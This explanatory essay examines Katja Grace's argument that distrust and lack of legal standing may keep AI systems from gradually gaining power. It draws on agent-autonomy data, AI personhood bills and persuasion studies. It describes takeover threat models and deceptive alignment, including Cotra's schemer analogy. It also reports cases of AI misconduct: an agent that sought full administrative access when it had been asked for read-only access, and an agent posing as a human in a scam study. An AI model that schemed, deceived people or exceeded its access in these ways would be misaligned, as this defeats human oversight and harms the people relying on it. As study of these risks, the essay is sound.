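# The trust objection: can AI systems gain the standing needed to accumulate power?

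## What does the trust objection say?

The trust objection is that intelligence alone may not bring advanced AI systems power in a world that humans still run. People who become powerful also depend on trust, legal rights, money, allies and position, and humans may refuse these things to AI systems. The objection comes from Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) listed sixteen gaps in the usual argument that AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning a risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. "The trust objection" is only a label for points that Grace made under three of the sixteen headings and did not join into a single argument.

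Trust means willingness to rely on someone or something when failure or betrayal would be harmful. Trustworthiness means deserving that reliance, whether or not others can tell. People easily trust a swindler who has good references, and they may not trust an honest newcomer who has none. Standing is broader and covers the rights, roles, reputation and relationships through which a society lets someone act, own things, collect pay and get a hearing.

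### The argument Grace was answering

The usual case for AI risk has three steps. First, superhuman AI systems, by which Grace means systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, will probably be goal-directed. Companies will want systems that can take an objective and achieve it, and training may also produce goals that nobody intended. Second, those goals will probably be very bad for people, since nobody knows how to specify a goal that is both useful and safe, or how to make sure that a trained system ends up with it. Third, misaligned systems, whose goals conflict with what their developers or users intend, gain control over the future against humanity's wishes.

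AI systems could take over quickly or gradually. In a fast takeover, an AI system destroys humanity outright, either because it can already design very powerful technologies and strategies or because it improves itself until it can. In a gradual takeover, AI systems accumulate more power and resources than humans have because they are far more intelligent.

The trust objection concerns whether AI systems could take over, not whether they will have goals or whether those goals will be bad. It applies mainly to gradual takeover. A system that could build a decisive weapon in a week would have little need for income or a good reputation. But a system that had to accumulate power over years in an economy run by humans would have to get most of it from humans, who could refuse.

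Grace replies to the fast route with an argument that doesn't involve trust. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a famously brilliant scientist. Grace concludes that one mind somewhat better than a human's should not outdo a whole society's research.

### Why an employer might turn an AI agent away

An AI agent pursues a goal by choosing and taking its own actions. Tool AI does a task for a person who sets the goal and makes the decisions. In Grace's view, an agent's real competitor is a person using the best tool AI available at the time. For example, an agent that made pictures would have worked much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist using an image generator in late 2022.

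Agents might keep some advantages. There may be no tool with the same abilities, an agent can fit each small choice to the final goal, and an ability inside one's own head is smoother to use than a separate instrument. Grace expects this smoothness to matter mostly in quick, minor tasks. Someone good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but anyone facing a large financial decision can take the time to use a calculator. She therefore suggests that the agent's lead is "conceivably" small in large, important jobs.

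If the lead is small, trust can decide who gets the job. Under the heading "Trust", Grace writes that AI agents have a serious disadvantage as employees because people do not understand them well enough to know what they value or how they will behave in a given case. A slightly misaligned agent does the job less well, and even an aligned agent has a lower expected value to an employer who has no good way to verify its alignment. Grace calls AI systems "intrinsically untrustworthy", which conflates these two problems. Doing the job less well because of misalignment is a failure of trustworthiness, while the employer's uncertainty is a lack of trust that puts aligned and misaligned agents alike at a disadvantage.

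Some invented figures make the mechanism plain. Suppose that a person with tool AI produces work worth 100, after allowing for that person's own mistakes. An agent produces work worth 110, but has a 2% chance of a hidden failure that would cost 1,000. The expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, so the agent is worth 110 − 20 = 90, and the employer keeps the person. An agent that produces 130 under the same risk is worth 110 and gets the job. More generally, an employer who goes by expected value picks the agent when

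A − pL > H

where A is the agent's output, p the chance of failure, L the loss if it happens and H the output of the person with tools. Here the break-even output is 120.

Distrust therefore leads the employer to reject an agent between 100 and 120, even though the agent is better at the work. Above 120, the employer hires the agent despite distrusting it just as much. So the objection requires AI agents to be only mildly better than people with tools, and it weakens as they improve.

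The agent's break-even output also rises with the cost of failure. It is 102 if a failure would cost 100, and 300 if it would cost 10,000. Employers could therefore reasonably let an agent do their filing but not their payroll, which fits Grace's own expectation that people keep the job "if trustworthiness matters".

Verification matters just as much. Suppose the risk is 2% because one agent in fifty is certain to fail and the other forty-nine are sound. Each sound agent is worth 110, but an employer who cannot tell which are sound values all fifty at 90 and hires none. A reliable test would get the forty-nine hired without any change in the agents. Since the employer acts on an estimate of p, a false estimate can get a bad agent hired too. An employer who believes the risk is 0.5% will value the agent at 105 and hire it, whatever the true risk is.

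In Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI and Whether the X-Risk Case*, a 2023 podcast interview, Grace made two remarks that bear on employment, though she added little about trust itself. The first was that employers want staff who know their role and stick to it, so there is a commercial reason to avoid building the most single-minded agents. The second was that a misaligned system that has to do what humans want in order to keep running cannot spend all its thinking on its own goals. This constraint applies even to agents that are hired, provided someone would notice if their work got worse.

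### Why intelligence may not buy standing

An AI system could be employed everywhere and still have no money, rights or position of its own. Grace addresses this in "Human success isn't from individual intelligence" by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can get drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture, electronics and information. Most of Bob's power comes from other people's discoveries and from institutions that let many people coordinate.

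How much of that inheritance a person can use depends on their place in society, including whether they have a job, a wage, citizenship or the presidency, and whether anyone listens to them. AI systems that draw power from the same inheritance will depend on what humans allow them. Grace suggests that AI systems without humans' legal rights may be at a disadvantage in trade, in politics and in gaining power generally.

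Pay is the most concrete part of this. Grace expects that AI systems will usually sell their intellectual work into the wider economy, as a household does, rather than keep the knowledge to themselves. Society then gets most of the benefits, and the worker gets wages. But AI systems will probably not receive wages, since they don't need them to do the work they were trained for, and people will probably own them and collect the proceeds. A human genius can grow rich by selling good work year after year, but an AI system doing the same work would make its owner rich instead.

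She allows for one exception, in which an AI system that writes advertisements slips in material that slightly furthers its own goals while still meeting the brief. The exception looks broader than her example suggests, because an unpaid system that runs a company's purchasing decides where money goes without owning any. The lack of a wage therefore shows only that AI systems will not accumulate property in the ordinary way.

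In the section "Intelligence may not be an overwhelming advantage", Grace widens the list of things that help people gain power to include money, social standing, allies, evident trustworthiness and freedom from discrimination. Trustworthiness has to be evident because it helps someone win contracts only if others can see it. The gradual route to takeover assumes that a lead in intelligence will eventually beat a lead in all of these, and she knows of no reason to think so. If Charlotte is cleverer than David but David has more of everything else, it would not be odd for David's existing control to bring him still more, whereas the case for takeover needs Charlotte to overtake him.

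Her evidence is mixed. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are only somewhat cleverer than the public, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not especially powerful. These examples support the modest claim that intelligence is one advantage among several, but they are much weaker evidence about systems far outside the human range.

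Grace anticipates that objection and answers with an example from chess. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, about 2,000 points separate the best human players from the worst, while somewhere between 400 and 2,800 points separate amateur play from random moves. Humans therefore differ a good deal in ability, and if intelligence dominated everything else, the effect ought to show among them. But the example compares the human range only with the range below it, and doesn't show how far ability could extend above the best humans, where the AI systems in question would be.

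To have a place in the economy, an AI system must be able to make agreements and keep them, as well as be useful. Grace (2023) offers an analogy in *We don't trade with ants*, a reply to the argument that powerful AI would not bother to trade with humans, just as humans do not trade with ants. She argues that humans would gain a lot from hiring ants if they could. By her rough estimate, a colony of a million could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 a day. The obstacle is that humans cannot tell ants what they want, and perhaps also that an ant lacks the memory to keep a commitment it made five minutes ago. Grace was asking whether AI would trade with humans, but the same requirements apply to whether humans would trade with AI. AI systems can obviously communicate, so the remaining question is whether people will believe their promises.

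### The argument as premises and a conclusion

Grace's points fit together as two strands that reach the same conclusion. Each premise below comes with the reply that threatens it most. The employment strand runs:

1. In most important work, an AI agent is only mildly better than a person with tool AI. (Large gains in what agents can do would make this false.)
2. People cannot verify that a given agent is aligned, so they count an expected loss against every agent. (An agent that wins trust it does not deserve will make them count too little.)
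3. Where a failure would be costly, this expected loss is bigger than the agent's advantage, and people act accordingly. (Evidence that people already hand costly work to AI agents tells against this.)
4. So people with tools will keep much of the work that matters most.

The standing strand runs:

5. An individual's power comes mostly from access to what a society has built up, and standing governs that access. (A group of AI systems large enough to act as a society of its own might not need it.)
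6. Humans can withhold standing from AI systems, and the systems' earnings go to their owners. (Persuasive AI systems may talk people into granting it, and evidence on how people treat AI now shows how firmly they withhold it.)
7. An AI system without standing cannot make up for the lack through intelligence alone. (A human proxy, meaning a person who uses their own standing to do what an AI system wants, knowingly or not, would get round this. So might help from other AI systems.)
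8. So AI systems that humans refuse standing will gain power slowly, if at all.

From 4 and 8 together:

9. Greater intelligence does not by itself make it likely that AI systems will gradually take control from humans.

The strands can fail separately. If AI agents become common in businesses, the employment strand looks weak, but the agents may still own nothing and have no vote. If a country gave AI systems full legal rights, employers there could still prefer to hire people.

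The conclusion is only that intelligence does not guarantee power. This is enough to block the inference on the gradual route, but it is consistent with AI systems gaining power.

### How far Grace meant it to reach

Grace describes distrust as one further force acting against AI systems, and says that they may be powerful enough for people to accept the risk and use them anyway. She also guesses that AI systems will be better than humans at absorbing humanity's stored information and at coordinating with one another, which are the abilities that matter in her account of human success. She writes that AI systems might take power in the long run as they grow more capable, if nothing else about the situation changes.

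Most of the sections end with a sketch of how the world might look if the objection holds. The section on intelligence describes a world with many AI systems that have their own aims. They own no property, do not vote and earn no pay, and almost nobody gives them weight in decisions. These limits, and people's general suspicion of them, keep them from gaining much power. But they argue very persuasively and humans cannot silence them, so there is a permanent danger that people will choose to give them power, moved by claims that AI systems are an oppressed and suffering minority. The main safeguard is a widespread understanding that the AI systems are psychopaths who want power for pointless ends. This is not very comfortable, because human safety depends on a belief that the AI systems have a strong reason to try to change.

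Grace did not think that the sixteen gaps together rule out the danger. In 2022 she concluded that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Around New Year 2023 she told van der Merwe and Stafforini, who write the newsletter *Future Matters*, that her standing estimate of the chance of doom from AI was 7%, and that almost every part of the argument needed to be more quantitative. Later that year, on the podcast Hear This Idea, she put the chance of the world being destroyed at about 19%, said it might have risen since she last calculated it, and said that none of the counterarguments was a knockdown.

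A shorter version followed in 2024. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a wiki page that Grace wrote with Nathan Young and Josh Hart, calls the overall case for AI risk "suggestive but not watertight" and lists seven counterarguments and open questions. It covers standing in a few lines, which say that many things besides intelligence help in gaining power and that AI systems will not necessarily have them in abundance. Grace, Young and Hart add that they do not know why intelligence should win out in the end. The page also keeps the comparison between AI systems and humans with good tools. It drops the separate entry on trust, and with it the claim that AI agents make risky employees, which gives the objection its name.

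## Do people withhold trust and standing from AI systems?

When Grace wrote in 2022, hardly anyone had an AI agent to trust or distrust. By the end of 2026 many people did, and they had given AI systems much more trust than standing. They relied on the systems for a great deal, including some work where mistakes have serious consequences, but let them hold almost nothing in their own name.

### Access in stages

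The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best recent argument that people withhold trust and standing from AI systems and will continue to do so. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, much as electricity did, however fast the underlying methods improve. One reason is that organisations give a system consequential jobs only after it has done less critical ones reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so it would never be given consequential decisions.

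Grace's employers distrust agents because nobody can verify what the agents value. Employers who grant access in stages can judge an agent by its record instead. In terms of the hiring rule above, they estimate the chance of failure while a failure would still do little harm. An agent that keeps passing eventually gets the job, so distrust only delays it. The method assumes that a system will behave the same way once the stakes rise. Deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well under observation in order to pursue other goals later, would make that assumption false.

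Self-driving cars are the main evidence. Better driving software lets cars operate in more conditions, which yields better data for improving the software. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, went through a similar loop in a few hours by playing against itself. The cars needed more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could expand on the last. The market also seems to have rewarded caution. Waymo, which has a reputation for conservative deployment, leads on safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety results, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax. Tesla was facing lawsuits and regulators, and the outcome was still open.

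Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety helped to cause these results. But four companies are a small sample, and a car crash is public and easy to blame on the maker. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast driving with social media, where recommendation algorithms spread everywhere despite the many harms attributed to them, because it is very hard to trace a particular harm to the product. Much office work is closer to social media in this respect, since a slightly skewed purchasing decision leaves no obvious evidence of harm.

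Narayanan and Kapoor also drew on a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old. A more complex product, a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tests partly measured how well it repeated the doctor's conclusion. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt such tools slowly, and regulators often require them to.

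### The boldest users

Scott Alexander and colleagues replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that this evidence covers only the most cautious adopters, while the boldest determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that buys a sepsis predictor has to hold meetings, pay a vendor and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can open ChatGPT. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In a survey of programmers, 62% already used AI to write code and another 14% planned to.

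These figures cover people who consult an AI system and then act themselves. A doctor who types in a treatment plan and asks whether anything is missing is using tool AI, as Grace expected people to do. The figures show that people may not follow their institution's caution about AI, but they don't show that employers prefer agents.

They are also weak evidence of how much work AI does. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Alexander and colleagues think hours are a poor measure of importance. They give the example of a suspicion that US officials took tariff rates from a chatbot, which would have required only a single session. Several news outlets raised the suspicion in 2025, but the US government denied it and it remains unproven.

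They care most about adoption by AI labs, the government and the military. The labs face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and already use their newest models. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, and slow adoption in hospitals is weak evidence about adoption in AI labs. This is a serious problem for the trust objection, because if a few institutions can hand AI systems a great deal of power, everyone else's caution doesn't protect against those systems.

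### What programmers let an agent do

Programmers who use Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, let it edit files and run commands for them, so their habits are better evidence about agents than those of doctors who ask a chatbot for advice. When Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* in February 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval. The paper found that users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

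People can trust an agent more and also interrupt it more often. A user who approves every command rarely needs to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad command at the prompt. Once they let the agent run without approving each command, they have to watch it and interrupt to catch a mistake. Experienced users interrupted more often, whereas they would have interrupted less if they had simply stopped paying attention.

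Some of the rise in auto-approval may have causes other than trust. People who found the agent unreliable had probably quit long before their 750th session, so the experienced group leaves out many users who distrusted it. Anthropic also notes that users had to turn auto-approval on, so part of the rise may reflect the time they took to change the setting. But the longest stretches of work do suggest growing trust. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models alone are unlikely to explain it.

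Most of this trust carried little risk. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Nearly half were in software engineering, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That fits Grace's expectation that people hold back where a failure would do serious damage. But humans were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security holes, which fits less well. Anthropic explains this partly by the difficulty of approving each step as the steps multiply. In that case, people check less on long jobs because checking is tedious, whether or not the agent has earned their trust.

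Later figures make the checking look even weaker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission, although they rejected 39% of the agent's plans. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers were each shown one plainly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work, and Anthropic was using the results to justify a change to its product. But the decline looks very much like fatigue. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that a person who has to approve everything tends to become a rubber stamp.

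Anthropic responded by taking the user out of most of these decisions. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have by default used an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The check is a form of distrust, which is sometimes justified. Inside Anthropic, it stopped an agent that had been asked to set up read-only access to billing and tried to use a role with full administrative control. But users now rely on one AI system to restrain another, though Anthropic still advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

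### Grace's scenario against the record

In Grace's sketch of a world where the objection holds, AI systems own no property, don't vote, earn no pay and have little influence on decisions, and people are generally suspicious of them.

She was right about property and pay, at least in the United States. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains that US law does not recognise AI systems as persons with their own rights and duties. An AI system therefore cannot legally own its earnings. Since 2022, legislators in 12 states have introduced bills to prevent AI systems from gaining that status, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted them.

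Oklahoma's House passed one of these bills by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Cody Maynard, said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", as quoted in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*. The bill then stalled in the Senate, but Maynard told HPPR for *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) that many other bills had stalled too. The idea has support among Democrats too. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that a bill from Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, would deny AI personhood and stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

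The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would practically write Grace's prediction about wages into law. Under the bill, an AI system could not own property, including financial accounts and digital assets, and whatever it generated would belong to the person responsible for it. It also could not serve as a director, officer or manager of a company. Owners and users would be responsible for harm their systems cause, which gives them a reason to keep watching those systems. Refusing standing to AI systems can therefore make people more careful about trusting them.

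The bans that have passed change little for now, because AI systems had no rights to lose. AI Frontiers points out that the bans' main effect is to prevent judges from recognising AI personhood later. They also leave open whether AI agents may run a company, which is itself a legal person.

Refusing AI systems legal standing may make them harder to hold to account. The researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that advanced AI systems should perhaps be able to own property and make contracts, so that the law has a way to penalize them. A court could fine an agent that had money, or cut off its computing power, and an agent with goals of its own would have reason to avoid this. An agent that owned nothing would have less to lose. AI Frontiers takes the argument seriously and opposes broad bans, but it concedes Grace's concern that a highly capable AI system could use property, contracts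 and control of companies to amass wealth or political power. Because AI systems are easy to copy, giving them the vote could also let one company create an enormous number of voters. Owning property would clearly benefit an AI system, but it is still unknown whether the threat of losing that property would restrain it.

AI systems do not vote in public elections, but one has a vote on the board of Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund. The fund's *Board of Directors* lists the system, called SKAI, as having joined on September 26, 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) calls it an independent voting member that draws on the board's decisions since 2008. SKAI has since taken part in a meeting led by the prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*. This looks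 like the clearest exception to Grace's scenario. But SKAI runs on the fund's own premises, and whoever operates it can presumably retrain it or switch it off before a vote, so it would not meet the standard of independence expected of a human director.

Albania's AI "minister", Diella, has even less of a position. Prime Minister Edi Rama announced the appointment in September 2025 and promised incorruptible public tenders. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and that the official cabinet list left Diella out. The decree instead made Rama responsible for the "virtual minister". One IT specialist called Diella "just a chatbot", and a month after the announcement there was no evidence that it decided anything.

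Grace's scenario differs most from what has actually happened in how much AI systems influence decisions. Doctors, lawyers and officials routinely consult AI systems, and programmers accept most of what an agent proposes. People can do all of this without regarding the system as a colleague or a citizen.

People distrust AI systems, but more in some settings than in others. Legislators who vote almost unanimously against rights for AI systems are wary of them, and so is a company that screens its own agent's commands. People are much more relaxed in daily use. For example, a programmer can agree with Maynard about the hammer and still approve an agent's next fifty commands without reading them.

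### Lent access and held standing

Nearly everything that AI agents can use belongs to someone else, who can withdraw access, just as a client can change the password to an account that a bookkeeper uses to pay bills. For instance, some of the agents in Anthropic's February data appeared to trade cryptocurrency with little supervision. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real, but if they were, the coins belonged to a customer.

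An AI system would hold standing itself if it had a right or role that other people had to respect even when its owner or developer objected. By this test, SKAI's vote and Diella's title are also lent. So the premise that humans can withhold standing from AI systems has held up well so far. The premise that people will keep agents out of high-stakes work has held up less well, because lending access feels much safer than granting a right when the lender expects to be able to take it back.

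How safe that is depends on what taking it back would cost. Suppose that a firm suspects its agent of working against it, and puts the probability at q. If it keeps a bad agent it loses L, and if it withdraws access it pays C, the cost of doing without the agent. A firm that goes by expected value withdraws when

qL > C, or q > C/L

Let L be 1,000. If a competent employee can take over tomorrow and C is 20, a suspicion of just over 2% is enough for the firm to withdraw. If the firm has let such employees go and C is 300, it will tolerate a suspicion of almost 30%. If C is 1,000 or more, it will never withdraw, even if it is certain that its suspicion is right. The firm has the same legal right to withdraw in all three cases.

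C tends to rise with use. Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. People who do half their work through an agent may find it hard to go back. Albania's government may soon become dependent in the same way. In the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a 2026 statement on public purchasing, Rama set out plans for Diella to assemble a file on every business from more than 40 public registers, and to oversee technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. Officials would still make the decisions, but they would choose among bids that Diella had helped to assess, and removing Diella would mean rebuilding the way the state buys things. People could lose control step by step in this way, a process known as gradual disempowerment, without granting AI systems any rights.

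It also matters who can withdraw access. Regulators, who had no stake in Cruise's success, took away its licence, and passengers had other ways to get around. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025 after an untested update and posted abuse for hours. Its owner briefly took it offline and then restored it, and according to Alexander and colleagues, millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

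## Could an AI win trust it does not deserve?

A firm that can withdraw an agent's access will do so only if it suspects a problem. A misaligned system could keep that suspicion low by persuading people to rely on it, and Grace feared that AI systems could gain standing this way. It could also behave well until people relied on it, since a long clean record could make the expected loss from a bad agent look small.

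### How well AI systems persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

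The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of humans. They moved opinion 8.2 points further than random laypeople did, and 5.6 points further than the top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics and had done about eight hours of paid preparation. They beat professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, by 5.9 points.

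This advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues then coached the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI, but they were still 4.1 points behind. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the coached debaters did equally well.

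The slower AI systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across the experiment the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. So the AI systems seem to have won by giving people more reasons than they could check. A committee that accepted only short written submissions and took a week to read them would presumably remove much of this advantage.

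In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI system increased donations by 21.3 pence per person over a control conversation, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase from canvassers whose firm had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. However, the sums were tiny and the cause was popular.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new donation. To keep people's support, an AI system would have to keep talking to them. Chatbots already do that, but nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

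*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found a similar advantage over campaign advertising. Chatbots increased support for cheaper college tuition for immigrants without legal status by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. But the video lasted a minute at most, so some of the difference may come from how long people spent on the subject.

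None of this shows that people trust AI. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well the arguments worked, not how willing people are to rely on an AI system when a failure would hurt them. They did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI system, or ask them to guess. Changing someone's mind about a policy is also much easier than getting a legislature to grant a right, since a legislature hears from opponents and can take months to decide.

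### A week with a false friend

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, came closer to testing trust. They studied romance-baiting, a scam in which criminals befriend people by text for weeks or months before steering them into fake cryptocurrency investments. The researchers told 22 volunteers to expect a week of WhatsApp chats with two people. One of the two was actually an AI agent that added typing errors and delays to its messages and had instructions to deny being an AI. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

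The volunteers trusted the AI agent more, and 46% installed its app, compared with 18% for the human partner. They also sent it most of their messages. When the agent forgot a name or introduced itself twice, they accepted a human-sounding excuse. Some volunteers suspected that it was an AI, but nearly all of them convinced themselves that it wasn't.

With 22 people, those percentages mean about ten installations for the agent and four for the humans. The agent recommended a productivity app and the humans recommended a puzzle app, which may explain some of the gap. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and real scammers might have done better. The agent's lead was clear on emotional trust but not on the questions about reliability, which are closer to what an employer would care about.

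The volunteers also thought they were trusting a person. An AI system that poses as a human gets the standing people give other humans, so it avoids the refusal that Grace describes. This works only where nobody checks its identity. An AI posing as a friend on WhatsApp can get someone to install an app, but it would struggle to open a bank account or join a board.

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily. But the gangs kept the last stage, in which they take the target's money, for senior human specialists, and insiders thought it too important to automate.

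### When people know that it is an AI

Telling people that an AI wrote a message may not make it less persuasive, though we would expect it to if people distrust AI systems. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinion by almost ten points on average. About 92% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the message was, how accurate people thought it was or whether they would share it. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* notes that the data are from 2024 and that the texts were deliberately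 factual, which may have made readers less sceptical than they usually are about AI.

Selling may be different. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) cites an older experiment by Luo and colleagues in which purchases fell by over 79% when customers learned that the seller was an AI. One explanation is that readers can judge an argument without trusting its source, but customers have to rely on the seller. That would support the trust objection, because handing over power is more like buying than reading. But customers have much more experience with AI now, and newer experiments on advice suggest the opposite.

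In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer puzzles in physics, probability and logic, and then discuss some of them with an adviser. People sided with AI advisers 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. They also gave AI advisers more credit than human advisers for a good record. Unlike Grace's employers, who start out suspicious, these participants relied heavily on AI from the start and relied on it less only when they saw evidence that its advice was wrong. Little depended on their answers, though, so the experiment is weaker evidence about decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences.

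In *Personalized to Persuade*, a 2026 experiment with 407 people, an AI assistant argued against an expert's recommendation in a fictional scenario. The results suggest that people defer to the assistant more readily than to the expert. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI relied on it more but did not report trusting it more. Asking people whether they trust AI may therefore be a poor way to learn what they will let it decide.

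Researchers at Google DeepMind tested something closer to a misaligned system in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). They gave the company's Gemini 3 Pro model a hidden goal and had it discuss public policy, finance or health with people in Britain, the US and India. The nine studies had 10,101 participants, some of whom read information cards instead of talking to the model. The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour, including in tasks that involved money, but the results varied by subject and country. Using manipulative tactics more often did not reliably make it more successful. Because the researchers supplied the goal, the studies don't test whether a model would choose to manipulate people.

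Grace counters that people adapt. In a contest, a better attack often brings a better defence, and she imagines a world in which much better advertisements are "soon met by much better immune responses". Likewise, an AI prosecutor would face an AI defence lawyer. AI systems could then be far more persuasive than any human without gaining much more from it.

There is now some evidence that a warning can help people resist persuasion by AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to an AI system that was trying to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that such systems can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side. The warning cut the change in their views by about 48%, or roughly two points on a 100-point scale. It did not significantly lower their trust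 in AI generally, and also telling people which side the system would take did not make the warning more effective.

The label and the warning probably worked differently because a label tells readers who wrote a message, while the warning told them that the writer might have a motive. People tend to resist someone they know is trying to persuade them. But about half of the effect remained even though participants read the warning just before the conversation. This defence also works only if people think the system has a motive, and a system that never seemed to want anything would give them little reason to be on guard.

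### Behaving well until trusted

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, explained deceptive alignment with an analogy in a 2021 guest post for the blog Cold Takes. An eight-year-old inherits a $1 trillion company. The child has no trusted adult to ask for help and can use only interviews and work trials to choose someone to run it. Some applicants are "saints", who really want to help. "Sycophants" will do whatever pleases the child in the short term. "Schemers" want the company for themselves and will behave perfectly until they have it.

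The child could ask the applicants for their plans, but can't tell a good plan from a bad one. Choosing the applicant who makes the decisions the child would make doesn't help, because someone who ran a company like an eight-year-old would ruin it. The child could also let each applicant run the company for a trial period, but a schemer would behave well until it ended.

The child stands for the people who train an AI system, and the applicants stand for the systems that training might produce. Cotra gives the example of a system that designs drugs. Learning physics and chemistry keeps improving its results, so it comes to value that learning for its own sake. Later it works out that its developers would train this interest away if they noticed it, so it designs drugs as helpfully as it can until the developers can no longer control it.

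Real developers are better off than the child because they can shape the applicants as well as choose among them, repeat a trial thousands of times and look inside the system. Cotra also notes that optimists expect training to find saints quite easily, or to produce systems with no long-term goals.

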